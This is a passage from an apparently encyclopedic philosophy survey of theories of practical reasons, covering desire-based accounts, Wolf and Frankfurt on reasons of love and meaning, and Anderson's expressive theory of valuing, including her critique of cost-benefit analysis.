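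T. M. Scanlon gives a less demanding account of desire. Someone who wants a new computer keeps thinking about its features, and they seem to him to be reasons to buy it. He may still judge that his old machine works well and that he has no reason to replace it. If he is right, the fact that his attention keeps returning to the new one does not give him a reason. Scanlon agrees that what attracts people can matter to what they should do. Many careers are worthwhile, and it makes sense to choose among those that appeal to you. But your reason to become a philosopher is that philosophy is a worthwhile way to spend a life, and its appeal to you is a condition on that being a good reason for *you*. This is close to Schroeder's account of Ronnie, except that Scanlon requires the activity to be worthwhile.

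Parfit adds that a want can change the facts that supply reasons. If you can't stop thinking about a haircut, getting one will let you work, and that is a reason to get one.

### Agony that nobody yet minds

Parfit's main argument against desire-based theories, in *On What Matters*, concerns future pain. Suppose I know that some event will later put me in agony, and even after thinking about this as carefully as anyone could, I have no desire now to avoid it. If only present desires give reasons, and nothing else I want depends on avoiding the agony, I have no reason to avoid it. But I obviously do have one. I will want the agony to stop once it begins, but that desire cannot provide the reason because it lies in the future.

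One response is to accept the conclusion. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, report that for Williams, even prudence gives reasons only to people who happen to have a prudent psychology. This view is consistent, but it is very hard to believe that people without such a psychology have no reason to avoid future agony.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, agrees with Parfit that I have a reason to avoid the agony, but argues that a desire-based theory can explain this reason. He uses Parfit's own account of pain, on which a sensation is agony only because the person having it intensely dislikes it, and she dislikes it for no reason. Parfit distinguishes disliking from desiring, partly because we can desire future things but dislike only what we feel now. Sobel replies that disliking may still be a kind of desire, and that even if it isn't, it is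 the sort of attitude for or against something that desire-based theories were meant to build on.

Sobel proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle to connect the future dislike with a present reason. If you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring that about. Parfit would object that this principle is itself a claim about what people should care about. Sobel answers that it only requires people to take account of what they will care about, without prescribing what that should be. He compares it to the demand that preferences be transitive, which desire-based theorists have always felt free to make. If Parfit still refuses to call the result a desire-based theory, Sobel would not dispute the name.

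Sobel's reply seems to answer the argument, but it weakens the idea that people need only act on what they want. On his view, a man who doesn't care about next year's agony still has a reason to prevent it, so his present desires no longer determine what he has reason to do.

### Does the radio man want anything?

One way to defend desire-based theories against Quinn is to deny that the radio man has a desire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's description of an ordinary desire, someone who wants tea tends to make some, but she also finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps thinking about it. The radio man has only the tendency to act. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he does not want to turn on radios. On their view, a desire gives a reason only because it disposes a person to feel attracted to something or averse to its absence. This answers Quinn's case, but it means giving up the simple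 view that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce an action.

Another defence is to count only the desires a person would have if she were better informed. This handles the petrol case, because the man would lose interest in the bottle if he knew what was in it. It helps less with the radio man, who has made no mistake. He can know everything about radios and still feel bound to turn them on. Sobel's theory can exclude him, because it gives authority to attitudes of *favouring* something, when they are accurately informed about what it is like, and the radio man does not favour anything about a playing radio. But the theory then excludes him because he lacks a favourable attitude, and the extra information makes no difference.

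Schroeder accepts that such people do have reasons, but very weak ones. When we say that someone has "no reason" to eat mud, we mean no reason worth mentioning. He rejects the assumption that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire and to how well the action serves it, so an overwhelming urge can give a negligible reason. Alex Gregory objects that Schroeder's theory still produces far too many reasons, since it counts as a reason any fact that helps explain why an action makes a desire more likely to be satisfied. Schroeder also needs another account of what makes a reason weighty, and a value-based theorist will suspect that this account relies on value.

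### When someone just feels like it

In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Chang (2004) argues that some reasons come from the value of things and others from the fact that we want them. She thinks Raz and Scanlon miss the second kind because they misdescribe wanting, which can be simple attraction. A diabetic who knows that he dislikes chocolate and that one bite would put him in a fatal coma can still feel drawn to a slice of chocolate cake, without believing or even being inclined to believe that he has any reason to eat it. A small child can want mashed carrots before she has the concept of a reason. Chang distinguishes this attraction from an urge because it is an attitude to something, and because we can sensibly ask whether there is a reason for it, as we can't with thirst.

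Chang tests whether attraction can give a reason with the old example of a donkey between two identical bales of hay. Suppose he feels like eating the one on the left, though not because of anything about it. It would be puzzling if he then went to the right. A value-based theorist might say the feeling is only a sign that he would enjoy the left bale more. But the bales are the same, so if he would enjoy it more, that can only be because he feels like having it. Chang thinks his feeling like the left one is a reason to take it even if he would enjoy both equally.

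Raz and Scanlon allow something similar. Raz says it would be irrational to take a pear when you want the banana and nothing else favours either. Scanlon often picks one of two routes to his office "just because I feel like it", and he concedes that this may count as a reason in a few trivial cases. Parfit grants that people who like the touch of velvet have a reason to go on touching it, although nothing about the sensation makes it right or wrong to like it. Chang argues that in each case the attraction itself provides the reason, and that it is hard to see why it should not also do so when the choice matters more.

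Her opponents could still treat feeling like something as a tie-breaker, to use once the proper reasons have run out, much as one might toss a coin. Chang's answer is a choice between an Italian and a Chinese dinner. If I feel like Chinese, that counts from the start, even when everything else favours Italian and may outweigh it. Someone with better value-based reasons to become a doctor may, all things considered, have most reason to become a philosopher because she is attracted to it. (An attraction in Chang's sense can be momentary, unlike what Harry Frankfurt calls caring about something.)

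Chang does not think attraction always counts. If you can save either one drowning stranger or two, what you feel like doing is irrelevant. So something else must determine when attraction is relevant, and she says little about what. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the feeling itself is what matters and looks instead to what such experiences do for us. But the dinner example is hard to dismiss, because when two meals are about equally good, most people would think it odd to be told that what they feel like eating has no bearing on which to order.

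### Which preference models the objection touches

The formal theory can model the radio man. He prefers radios to be on rather than off, his choices can be consistent, and a utility function can represent them. An economist who uses preferences as Thoma does, to summarise choices, could predict that he will turn radios on without asking whether he has any reason to do so.

The difficulty arises when a theorist treats the ranking as a source of reasons. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, describes a form of rational choice theory on which being rational means being disposed to make choices that maximise some measure. By that standard nothing is wrong with the radio man, and a playing radio has value for him. Brandom contrasts this with the view that people get reasons from ends they endorse as worth pursuing.

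The philosopher David Gauthier tried to stay within rational choice theory while setting stricter conditions on preferences. In *Morals by Agreement*, he identifies people's preferences from what they say as well as what they choose, and he holds that preferences give reasons only if they are stable under experience and reflection. On this view, a smoker who insists he would rather be healthy has conflicting preferences, and we can criticise his smoking. The same would apply to a radio man who says he doesn't care whether the radio is on. Brandom doubts that Gauthier can make these changes and still confine practical reasoning to finding the best means to one's ends.

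The radio man is less of a problem for Hausman's version, because Hausman takes a preference to be an evaluation that covers whatever the person considers relevant. The radio man considers nothing relevant, so he arguably has no preference for turning on the radio. But he turns it on anyway, which counts against the assumption that beliefs, preferences and constraints together determine what people choose. Calling the urge a whim would not help, because a person acting on a whim usually finds something momentarily appealing about the act, and the radio man finds nothing appealing about turning on the radio.

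Preferences can also go wrong when the person does evaluate the options. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose torture next Tuesday over a hangnail on Wednesday. His ranking can be complete and transitive, so it can satisfy a theory that requires only consistency. Broome's rule for describing options could make the ranking inconsistent by counting torture on Tuesday and torture on Wednesday as the same outcome, since the man ranks one above a hangnail and the other below it. But applying the rule this way assumes that the day gives him no reason to mind the torture less.

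## Acting for the sake of people, objects and activities one loves

On a value-based theory, Maya's reason for restoring the boat is something about the boat or her father. Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that philosophers often overlook reasons like Maya's because they recognise only self-interest and impartial morality as motives. *Psychological egoists* think that people only ever seek their own good, and *rational egoists* think that people are rational only when they do. Other philosophers accept both motives. Henry Sidgwick, for instance, held that a person has equally valid reasons to do what is best for herself and what is best "from the point of view of the universe". Wolf thinks that many of the reasons that make life worth living are neither self-interested nor impartially moral.

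### Wolf's cases

Wolf visits her brother in hospital because she loves him. She spends a depressing hour in a cramped room while he is irritable and in pain, and she doesn't believe that the hour is good for her. Her reason for going isn't duty, or that the visit is the best thing she could do for the world. Even if a sister does have a duty to visit, her brother might be hurt to learn that this was why she came.

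She also helps a friend move, and risks injuring her back by carrying his sofa down two flights of stairs. She gains nothing worth an injury, and she would not wrong him by suggesting a removal firm instead.

The night before a parade, a mother stays up sewing her daughter's butterfly costume so that the wings will stand out at a good angle, though she badly wants to sleep. Her duties as a parent don't require her to get the angle right, and there are more useful ways to spend a night's work.

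Wolf's other cases involve activities. She keeps reworking a philosophy article because she wants the argument to be sound and the writing clear. A better article might help her career, but she goes on improving it past the point where she knows or cares whether this is good for her, and she has no duty to write another draft. A cellist practises for the beauty of the music, and a gardener pulls up weeds for the sake of the garden she hopes to have. Both may spend more time on this than is good for them, and morality doesn't require them to do it.

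Wolf groups all of these together as *reasons of love* because in each case the person is responding to something outside herself. The word "love" may seem stretched when applied to a cello, which, unlike a brother, has no interests that anyone can serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the two uses, noting that someone who says she loves doing philosophy usually means that it is part of who she is and makes her life worth living. Wolf hesitates to say that she works "for philosophy's sake", which sounds pretentious, but she thinks the value of good philosophy keeps her working.

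She admits that some of these acts have moral merit and that all of them make her happier in some way, but says she has neither consideration in mind when she acts. She also denies that she does these things just because she wants to. She does want to, but for reasons, such as that a friend in hospital could use the company or that philosophy is interesting.

Everyday moral judgements suggest that people treat these reasons as a separate kind. Wolf observes that we are less critical of a lecturer who misses her office hours to hear a philosophy talk across town than of one who misses them for a hot bath. We are also less likely to call an amateur musician decadent for buying an expensive cello than for spending as much on a television. It would be hard to explain why we treat the talk differently from the bath if self-interest were the only alternative to morality.

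### When a reason of love is a good one

Wolf claims that acting for something one loves can be perfectly justified, if it is worthy of love, even when the action maximises neither one's own welfare nor the good of the world. She sees no reason why acting on a friend's behalf should need more justification than acting on one's own, or why it should have to be the most useful thing one could do for the world. She thinks that denying this would require assuming either rational egoism or the extreme view that people must always do whatever has the best results overall. She does not claim that love justifies whatever people do for it, or that people must always act on their reasons of love.

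These reasons can be bad in two ways. People may not know what is good for the thing they love, and so spoil a child or overwater a plant. They may also love something that does not deserve it, or love it more than it deserves. Wolf imagines a wonderful woman who gives up her career, home and friends to follow a man who everyone else can see is unworthy of her, and a teenager who signs over his trust fund to a cult. Ignorance can also lead people to misjudge their own interests or moral duties. But Wolf suspects that misplaced devotion is unique to love, since perhaps nobody can be too devoted to morality or to their own welfare.

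The requirement of worthiness also connects reasons of love with what Wolf calls meaning in life. In her view, a life has meaning when a person loves things that are worthy of love and can do something for them or with them. Loving something worthless isn't enough. Her examples are a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish and a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. A goldfish's comfort may have some worth, but hardly enough to merit a lifetime's devotion. Doing good without caring about it isn't enough either. If a man smokes cannabis all day and the smoke eases a sick neighbour's pain, this adds no meaning to his life if he doesn't care about helping her.

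### Does a thing have to be worth loving?

Harry Frankfurt agrees with Wolf that love gives people reasons, but he rejects the requirement that what they love be worthy. *Some Mysteries of Love* (Frankfurt, 2000) discusses Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. Williams said that if the man looks for a principle that permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt thinks that even "she's my wife" is a thought too many, and that the marriage is irrelevant, since the couple might detest each other. But if the man loves her, her being in trouble is already a reason for him to help.

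*Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt 2005) describes love as an involuntary concern for the existence and good of a particular thing, for its own sake, rather than as romance or infatuation. Nothing can substitute for the loved thing. Someone who gives to the poor may not mind which poor person gets the money, but a parent could not accept another equally charming child in exchange for her own. Love is a form of caring, which is more than wanting. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and would try to revive the desire if it began to fade, whereas someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb would not mind if the urge vanished. By this test, the man who turns on radios probably doesn't care about radios.

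Frankfurt holds that things are important to people only because of what they care about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. He argues for this general claim with a regress:

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so the thing must make an *important* difference.
3. To know whether it does, we must already be able to tell which differences are important, and the same question arises about them.
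4. The regress can stop only at a difference that someone actually cares about.

The first three steps show that we can't justify every judgement of importance by appealing to another. The last step is less secure, because a value-based theorist can stop the regress somewhere else. She can say, for instance, that preventing agony is important because agony is bad in itself. Frankfurt replies that nobody has a rational test for what is important in itself, but his reply depends on her accepting that importance requires such a test, and she may not.

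Frankfurt's own children are a more persuasive example. He says that he loved them before he knew much about their characters, and he suspects that he would still love them even if they turned out "ferociously wicked". They are precious to him because he loves them, and he did not come to love them by noticing their value. *Redenen voor liefde*, a Dutch reply to Frankfurt, objects that people spend an enormous amount of time explaining why they love someone, which suggests that they love for reasons. Frankfurt can answer that people often mistake the causes of their love for reasons.

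Wolf can accept most of what Frankfurt says about his children. In *Meaning in Life* (Wolf 2014), she explains that a reason of love is a reason to *do* something, such as help a friend move, and not a reason to love the friend. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun had taken her to mean the latter. Wolf's view therefore requires only that children be worthy of love, not that their parents love them because they have judged them worthy.

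The two philosophers also agree about many cases in which love goes wrong. Frankfurt thinks people can be mistaken about what they love, what loving it will involve, and what they really care about. Their loves can also conflict. He could therefore tell the woman who gives up everything that she has misjudged the man, and that she loves her friends too. But once she understands him and herself as well as she can, Frankfurt thinks that "there is nothing else to get right".

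To test the disagreement, we need a lover who has no illusions and no competing loves. Wolf discusses the philosopher Richard Taylor's variation on the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods make roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it always rolls back down. In Taylor's version, they take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Frankfurt thinks that, other things being equal, a life is better with something to love, whatever it is, so he should presumably count this as an improvement. Wolf replies that the work is as futile as before, and that the substance must have either made Sisyphus see something in stone-rolling that isn't there or dulled his mind so that he no longer notices how pointless it is.

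This reply isn't decisive. Suppose that Sisyphus is clever, knows that nothing will come of his work, and loves it anyway. Wolf can call him deluded only if he is wrong about the value of rolling stones, and Frankfurt denies that there is any such value for him to be wrong about. Wolf admits that she has no theory of objective value to settle the matter, and calls the problem unsolved. Value can't be whatever a community values, because whole societies have been wrong about art and morals. Another proposal is that things are valuable if a perfectly rational and sensitive judge would value them, but it is unclear why an imaginary judge's approval should make anything valuable. In 2014 Wolf added that by "objective" she need not mean what someone would value from a viewpoint without any interests or temperament, since someone with that viewpoint might find nothing valuable.

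The book version of the lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf 2010), includes comments by two critics who would drop objective value from the account. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that no normal adult gets full satisfaction from keeping a goldfish. Such a life would have no friendship in it, and nothing to learn or be proud of, so we suspect that anyone who claims to be fulfilled by it is deceiving herself. But for a child with a severe learning disability, looking after a fish might be a real challenge that brings him company and pride, and it could well make his life more meaningful. Arpaly thinks that facts about human needs explain both judgements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes a student who chose her university for its riding team, studied the history of horses and made most of her friends through riding. He fears that a theory of objective value would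 imply that her passion is meaningless.

Haidt's fear seems exaggerated, because Wolf expects that almost anything many people have valued over a long period really is valuable. Arpaly gives a good explanation of why we rarely meet anyone like the goldfish owner, but it doesn't settle what we should think of such a person if we met one.

Wolf's requirement matters most when the thing someone loves is bad. Frankfurt accepts that a person can love something they recognise as "utterly bad". He calls this a misfortune, but the person still treats the interests of what they love as reasons to act. A cult member, for example, might know that his leader is cruel and still love him wholeheartedly. If the leader's plans require someone to get hurt, the member will see a reason to help, and Frankfurt has no grounds for calling him mistaken unless helping conflicts with something else the member cares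 about. Frankfurt accepts that when people's loves conflict in this way, they may have no option except "to separate or to slug it out". Wolf can say that the member has no good reason to help, because the leader does not deserve such devotion. Most people would agree with her, although she can't yet explain what makes something deserve it.

### Love without fulfilment

In her lectures, Wolf often described the subjective side of meaning as a feeling of fulfilment. Robert Adams, in *Comment*, doubts that any such feeling is necessary. His example is Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler and lead a coup on 20 July 1944. The plot failed, and hundreds of people died as a result, including Stauffenberg. Someone who spoke to him that evening thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams considers Stauffenberg's life extremely meaningful, and would even if Stauffenberg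 had been too depressed at the end to see it that way. Stauffenberg may have found some consolation in having done what he could, but consolation is different from fulfilment. Adams suggests that it is enough to love something and act coherently out of that love.

Wolf concedes that the word "fulfilment" is misleading, because it suggests both pleasure and success. This helps her original argument, since a motive that needs no good feelings looks less like self-interest. Stauffenberg also gives her a real case, with much higher stakes than the costume example. According to Adams, most accounts suggest that he acted mainly out of love for Germany and saw the Nazis' crimes as his country's disgrace. This motive is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for humanity. But Adams notes that patriotism is also a dangerous love, and it had earlier led Stauffenberg to serve in Hitler's wars of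 aggression.

Arpaly also worries that Wolf seems to treat meaning as something people act for. A man who helps his wife because loving her makes his life meaningful has, once again, one thought too many. In her 2014 article, Wolf agrees that this motive would be unusual. People typically get involved with things simply because they love them, and if those things are worthwhile, their lives become more meaningful even though they weren't aiming at meaning.

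### Whether lovers seek their own satisfaction

A psychological egoist can accept all of Wolf's descriptions and still say that she sews the costume for the satisfaction of seeing her daughter happy. She will no doubt be pleased if the wings turn out well, but it doesn't follow that she sews them for the pleasure. She wants her daughter to have a good costume, and the pleasure comes from getting what she wanted, as it does for Butler's hockey player. If she had not cared about her daughter, watching the parade would not have made up for a lost night's sleep.

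The egoist may reply that Wolf has learned how good it feels to help her daughter, and now does it for the feeling. Suppose someone offers her a pill at midnight that will make her sleep soundly and wake up convinced that she finished the costume and that her daughter was thrilled with it. She will never remember the pill, and her daughter will go to the parade in an old coat. If Wolf were after the feeling, she should take the pill, which offers the same satisfaction and a night's sleep. A loving parent would refuse. The egoist could say that Wolf refuses the pill to avoid guilt, but the guilt would last only the few seconds before the pill erased her memory. Even that guilt is hard for the egoist to explain, because Wolf would feel it only if she cared about something besides her own feelings.

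The word "satisfaction" makes egoism seem more plausible than it is. A *desire* is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whereas a *person* is satisfied when she feels pleased. Stauffenberg and his fellow conspirators hoped to show the world that some Germans had stood up to Hitler. The world did learn of the plot, which satisfied that hope, but Stauffenberg was dead by then and could not feel pleased. If egoists mean only that people try to satisfy their desires in the first sense, they are saying that people try to get what they want, which might be anything.

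Frankfurt considers a subtler version of the egoist's argument, that people need something to love and may use what they love to meet this need. He imagines a man who tells a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. She would hardly conclude that he cares about her only because it makes him feel better. He benefits from loving her only if he cares about her for her own sake, so he can't get this benefit by pursuing his own good alone. Frankfurt also says that lovers identify with what they love, so that its interests become theirs. But the woman's interests become the man's because he already cares about her, so this doesn't show that his care is self-interested. If "self-interest" includes the good of everyone a person loves, egoism no longer rules out anything that Wolf describes.

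Egoists may find the cellist easier to explain, because she wants to play well *herself* and would not be content if someone else played. Her desire is partly about herself, but a desire about oneself need not be a desire for one's own good. She may keep practising when she knows she would be better off resting.

Wolf's cases therefore refute psychological egoism, which says that people act *only* for their own good and so is false if even one of the cases is genuine. They are weaker evidence against rational egoism, because showing that people act out of love does not show that they are right to. Wolf has to rely instead on her claim that a friend's good can justify an action as well as one's own can.

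These cases do not, on their own, refute preference maximisation. On the night before the parade, Wolf ranks sewing above sleeping, so she sews. Her ranking, like Maya's, need not be selfish. A critic would therefore have to show that a ranking leaves out or distorts something about reasons of love, not just that these reasons are unselfish.

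## Anderson's theory of action as an expression of what one values

Elizabeth Anderson thinks that a preference ranking leaves out how people value particular people and things. A preference compares options or outcomes, but people usually love, respect or admire a person or a thing. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (Anderson 1993) builds a theory of rational action on this difference. It holds that people act rationally when their actions adequately express how they value the people and things they are dealing with.

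### What valuing involves

Anderson describes valuing as a complex of positive attitudes that affects what a person notices, feels, thinks about, wants and does. Parents who love their children are alert to their needs, feel alarmed when the children get hurt, and take their welfare seriously when making decisions. Emotions help people see reasons. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), Anderson and Pildes give the example of a parent who sees her toddler poking a key into an electrical socket. Because she is alarmed, she sees this as an urgent reason to step in.

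These attitudes have to fit together. In *Making Sense of Value*, a review of Anderson's book, Piper (1996) points out that we would not say parents loved their children if they felt proud of the children's achievements but indifferent when the children were in danger.

Valuing something also differs from judging it valuable. Someone may laugh at a racist joke and then feel embarrassed because she doesn't think it deserved a laugh. Someone else may judge a joke funny but be too depressed to laugh. Anderson proposes that to judge something good is to judge that it makes sense to value it. She holds that a person's attitude makes sense if other people would endorse it after exchanging reasons with that person and trying to reach a common point of view.

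Wolf admitted that she could not explain what makes a thing worthy of love, and Anderson's test is one possible explanation. Wolf also asked why the approval of an ideal judge, who is imaginary, should make anything valuable, and Anderson's test invites the same question. Anderson answers that we can understand our own attitudes only in terms that also make sense to others.

People value things in many ways, which call for different feelings and conduct. We respect strangers, love our friends, appreciate paintings and use hammers. People admire musicians for their skill and dedication, but parents can love a newborn who has no accomplishments. They may rave about their daughter having her father's eyes without thinking that such eyes deserve anyone's praise. Some things matter to a person only because she values something else. Anderson mentions an ugly, useless gift that someone treasures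 because a loved one gave it to her. If the giver later became her enemy, she might sensibly stop cherishing it.

People also differ in what they value because they have different *ideals*, or ideas of the kind of person they ought to be. A connoisseur expects herself to notice subtle qualities in a painting, and a trade unionist expects himself to feel an injury to a fellow worker as his own. Because of their ideals, people think they ought to have certain desires. If I lost my desire for physical comfort, I would at most be odd, but if I lost my desire to stand up for my beliefs, I would think less of myself. A preference ranking could record both losses as changes in the order of my options, but it would not show that I regard only the second as a failing.

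### Acting on the reasons an attitude gives

According to Anderson and Pildes, to express an attitude in action is to act on the reasons it gives you. Suppose two people don't visit their mothers in hospital, one because she has a contagious illness and doesn't want to pass it on, the other because she wants to spare herself an unpleasant afternoon. Only the second seems callous. Avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason to turn off the television, but she is wrong to treat it as a good enough reason to stay away from her mother. Under an expressive theory, we therefore evaluate an act together with its goal, by asking whether someone with the right attitudes would do that act for the sake of that goal.

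Suppose Maya's friend Tom wants an old sea chart that costs \$80. She could buy it for his birthday or give him \$80, which he would spend on the same chart that afternoon. Either way, Tom ends the day with the chart and Maya is \$80 poorer. If only these results mattered, she should be indifferent, and if there were any chance that Tom would rather have something else, she should give him the money. Yet many people in her position would buy the chart. To choose it, Maya has to remember what Tom likes and treat that as a reason, which is part of being his friend, whereas she could give \$80 to someone she knew nothing about.

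Cash isn't always the colder gift. If Tom is behind on his rent, a thoughtful friend might notice and give him the money, and in some cultures wedding guests customarily give cash. Anderson and Pildes can allow for this, because they hold that what an act expresses depends on its public meaning as well as the person's intention. For example, teenagers who sound a car horn late at night may only mean to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration for the neighbours, because they haven't treated the neighbours' peace and quiet as a reason to stop.

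An act can also express an attitude without being a message to anyone. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she does not mean to communicate it. If Maya left the chart on Tom's doorstep without a card, he might never find out who gave it to him, but she would still have acted out of friendship.

Results matter a great deal in this theory. Maya would be a poor friend if she bought the chart without caring whether Tom would like it. Anderson and Pildes think we express concern for people largely by pursuing what is good for them, and that we should care about results because we should care about people.

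### Why people come before states of affairs

A *state of affairs* is a way things are or might be, such as Tom's having the chart or a forest's surviving. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that brings about the best state of affairs. Preference maximisation often has a similar form, except that each person goes by her own ranking of outcomes. Anderson argues that this way of thinking begins in the wrong place. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

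1. Something is valuable in itself if it makes sense to value it apart from valuing anything else.
2. Love, respect, admiration and affection are attitudes to people, animals and things.
3. It makes sense to care about most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things involved in them.
4. So most states of affairs have only derivative value, like the ugly gift.
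5. A theory that tells people only to produce the best states of affairs therefore leaves out what makes those states worth producing.

The third step fits ordinary cases well. For example, Maya wants Tom to recover from flu because she cares about him. Anderson adds that loving someone doesn't commit us to wanting her to go on living. If she is gravely ill, the best expression of love may be to wish her a quick and merciful death.

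Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree that things can be valuable for their own sake. One of their examples is a dress that people cherish because it belonged to Princess Diana. The dress's existence would be valuable only because the dress itself is, so a critic might get the explanation backwards by saying that people really value the state of affairs in which the dress exists. People may also think that nobody should destroy the dress, even if they don't think the world is better for containing it.

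Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that philosophers assign all value to states of affairs partly because they explain value in terms of preference. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers eating or having the apple, so preferences seem to be about states of affairs. If being valuable just means being worth preferring, then only states of affairs can be valuable. But people also cherish, admire and protect things, and it is hard to reduce all of these responses to preferences. Anderson goes further and denies that states of affairs ever have ultimate value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen see no need to deny this, and allow that both things and states of affairs can have ultimate value.

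On the other side, Tucker argues in *From an Axiological Standpoint* that only states of affairs can be goals. I can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but I can't aim to bring about Lucy herself. He also thinks it would be double counting to assign value both to Charlie, who is kind and diligent, and to the fact that Charlie is kind and diligent. Anderson can accept the point about goals. Maya's goal is that Tom should have the chart, and she pursues it for Tom's sake. Double counting is a problem only if we add values up, and Anderson doesn't think we should value people that way.

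Even so, Anderson's argument does not rule out maximising. A consequentialist can agree that states of affairs matter because of the people in them, and still tell us to bring about the best one. Money, for example, has only derivative value, but a charity can sensibly try to raise as much of it as possible. She also needs to show that valuing people gives us reasons besides reasons to produce good states. Respect may give us such reasons. If Tom refuses an operation that would benefit him, Maya's respect for him gives her a reason not to trick him into having it.

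### Prices and cost-benefit analysis

Anderson's theory leads her to reject cost-benefit analysis as a general method for public decisions. Economists using this method estimate how much the people affected would pay for a policy's benefits, or would need as compensation for its harms, and recommend the policy if the total for the benefits is larger. Suppose a developer would gain \$400,000 by draining a marsh, and each of 10,000 residents would pay up to \$30 to keep it. The residents' total is \$300,000, so the economists would recommend draining the marsh.

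This calculation comes out the same whether a resident would pay \$30 because she enjoys walking there or because she believes that people should leave some wild places alone. On Anderson's theory, her reason matters a great deal. Prices suit things that people value for their use, because something equally useful can usually replace them. But as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, people can value a wilderness because humans have never touched it, even if they could never visit it. A resident who values the marsh in this way is making a claim about how people should treat it. The developer can't answer her just by offering more money, because the offer gives her no reason to think she is wrong.

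Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that no government can preserve every marsh, and that money is only a convenient measure for comparing losses. The point about budgets is fair, but Anderson's theory implies that officials should also consider why people want the marsh kept, which they can't learn from a monetary total.

Anderson draws a similar conclusion about markets. She thinks that goods differ in kind because people properly value them in different ways, and that different social relations suit different goods. An owner may use, sell or throw away a hammer as she pleases, but nobody should treat a child that way. One of Anderson's test cases is commercial surrogacy, in which a couple pays a woman to bear a child for them. If she comes to love the child during the pregnancy, the contract still requires her to give it up, although we would welcome her love in other pregnancies.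 Anderson's objection does not extend to all payment, since a cellist who charges for concerts can still love the music.

### Scheffler on being vulnerable to what one values

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives an account of valuing close to Anderson's. He thinks that to value something is normally to believe that it is valuable, to be prone to various emotions about it, to experience those emotions as deserved, and to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he explains that this account rules out theories that treat valuing as simply a kind of desire or belief.

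Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He expects most people to be dismayed, even though they will not live to see it. A cancer researcher might see less reason to continue her work, lose her enthusiasm for it, and doubt that it was still worthwhile. The reasons she sees, her emotions and her belief in the work's worth would then weaken together, as we should expect if all three are part of valuing something.

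Scheffler also doubts that people would decide how to feel by weighing the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and oppression. He thinks this suggests that people care about more than getting the best outcome. A consequentialist could answer that people just assume the losses would be greater. Scheffler finds this implausible but admits that nobody can verify his guesses about how people would react.

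Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that people can value something without believing that it is valuable. In his example, Rafael thinks that watching professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts following the German players and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He considers his frustration perfectly appropriate, but still says that following football isn't worthwhile. If he keeps watching matches after the tournament ends, he seems to value football itself and not only the excitement of the tournament.

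This is a problem for Scheffler, whose account includes the belief. Anderson can handle it more easily because she already separates valuing something from judging it valuable. She describes a man called Max who is absorbed by his own good looks even though he thinks such vanity contemptible.

### Valuing in silence and valuing alone

In her book, Anderson says that to care about something in a distinctive way, a person must take part in a social practice that has norms for expressing that kind of care. Piper thinks this is much too strong, because people can value things secretly or express their feelings badly. Piper describes a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a small jewel box. She finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face inside instead of a ring. The man has broken the conventions for expressing love, but he may well love her.

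Piper also finds an apparent inconsistency. Anderson says that if a society has no adequate norms for expressing attitudes that its members endorse, they should invent some. But then people must be able to have these attitudes before there is any accepted way to express them.

The article with Pildes suggests a partial answer. It defines an attitude as a set of dispositions, and people may never get to act on a disposition. A prisoner with no way of reaching his daughter can still love her. Anderson and Pildes also accept that a lover may express his feelings so awkwardly that he drives the other person away, which may be what happened with the clown pin. But they deny that a father loves his daughter if he never pays attention to her interests or treats them as reasons. Piper could agree, since she thinks that anyone who really values something is disposed to act accordingly. Anderson can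 therefore still connect valuing with being *disposed* to act, but she should give up the claim that people can't value things without shared conventions. Conventions can still affect how well an act expresses what someone feels.

Piper's other main criticism concerns Anderson's test of whether an attitude makes sense. The test involves a discussion in which nobody competent is excluded, everyone has equal authority to criticise, and people argue from reasons they all accept. Piper imagines a man who has lived as an outsider in three communities. He knows each one better than its members do, and each has rejected him. He values solitude and facing up to his own mortality, while the people around him see the isolation of such a life as a reason against it. He doubts that he could ever make them understand, so he doesn't try. Piper still considers his values rational, because they are consistent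 with one another and he can explain them by his experiences and cite them as reasons for what he does.

This man may fare better on Anderson's test than Piper thinks. Anderson distinguishes what is valuable from what is important to a particular person, and she expects people with different histories to have different ideals. Others could therefore agree that solitude makes sense for *him* without wanting it themselves. Piper herself says his explanation would compel us to recognise the "rational integrity" of his perspective. But he does seem to be a counterexample to Anderson's further claim that people can understand themselves only by taking part in practices of justification.

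Piper's own standard has a different weakness. A bigot can meet it by explaining his contempt by his upbringing, citing that contempt as a reason and holding it consistently. Piper accepts that values can be rational in her sense and still be morally unacceptable. Anderson hopes for more from rationality, but according to a 1995 review of *Value in Ethics and Economics* in the journal *Hypatia*, her social account can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

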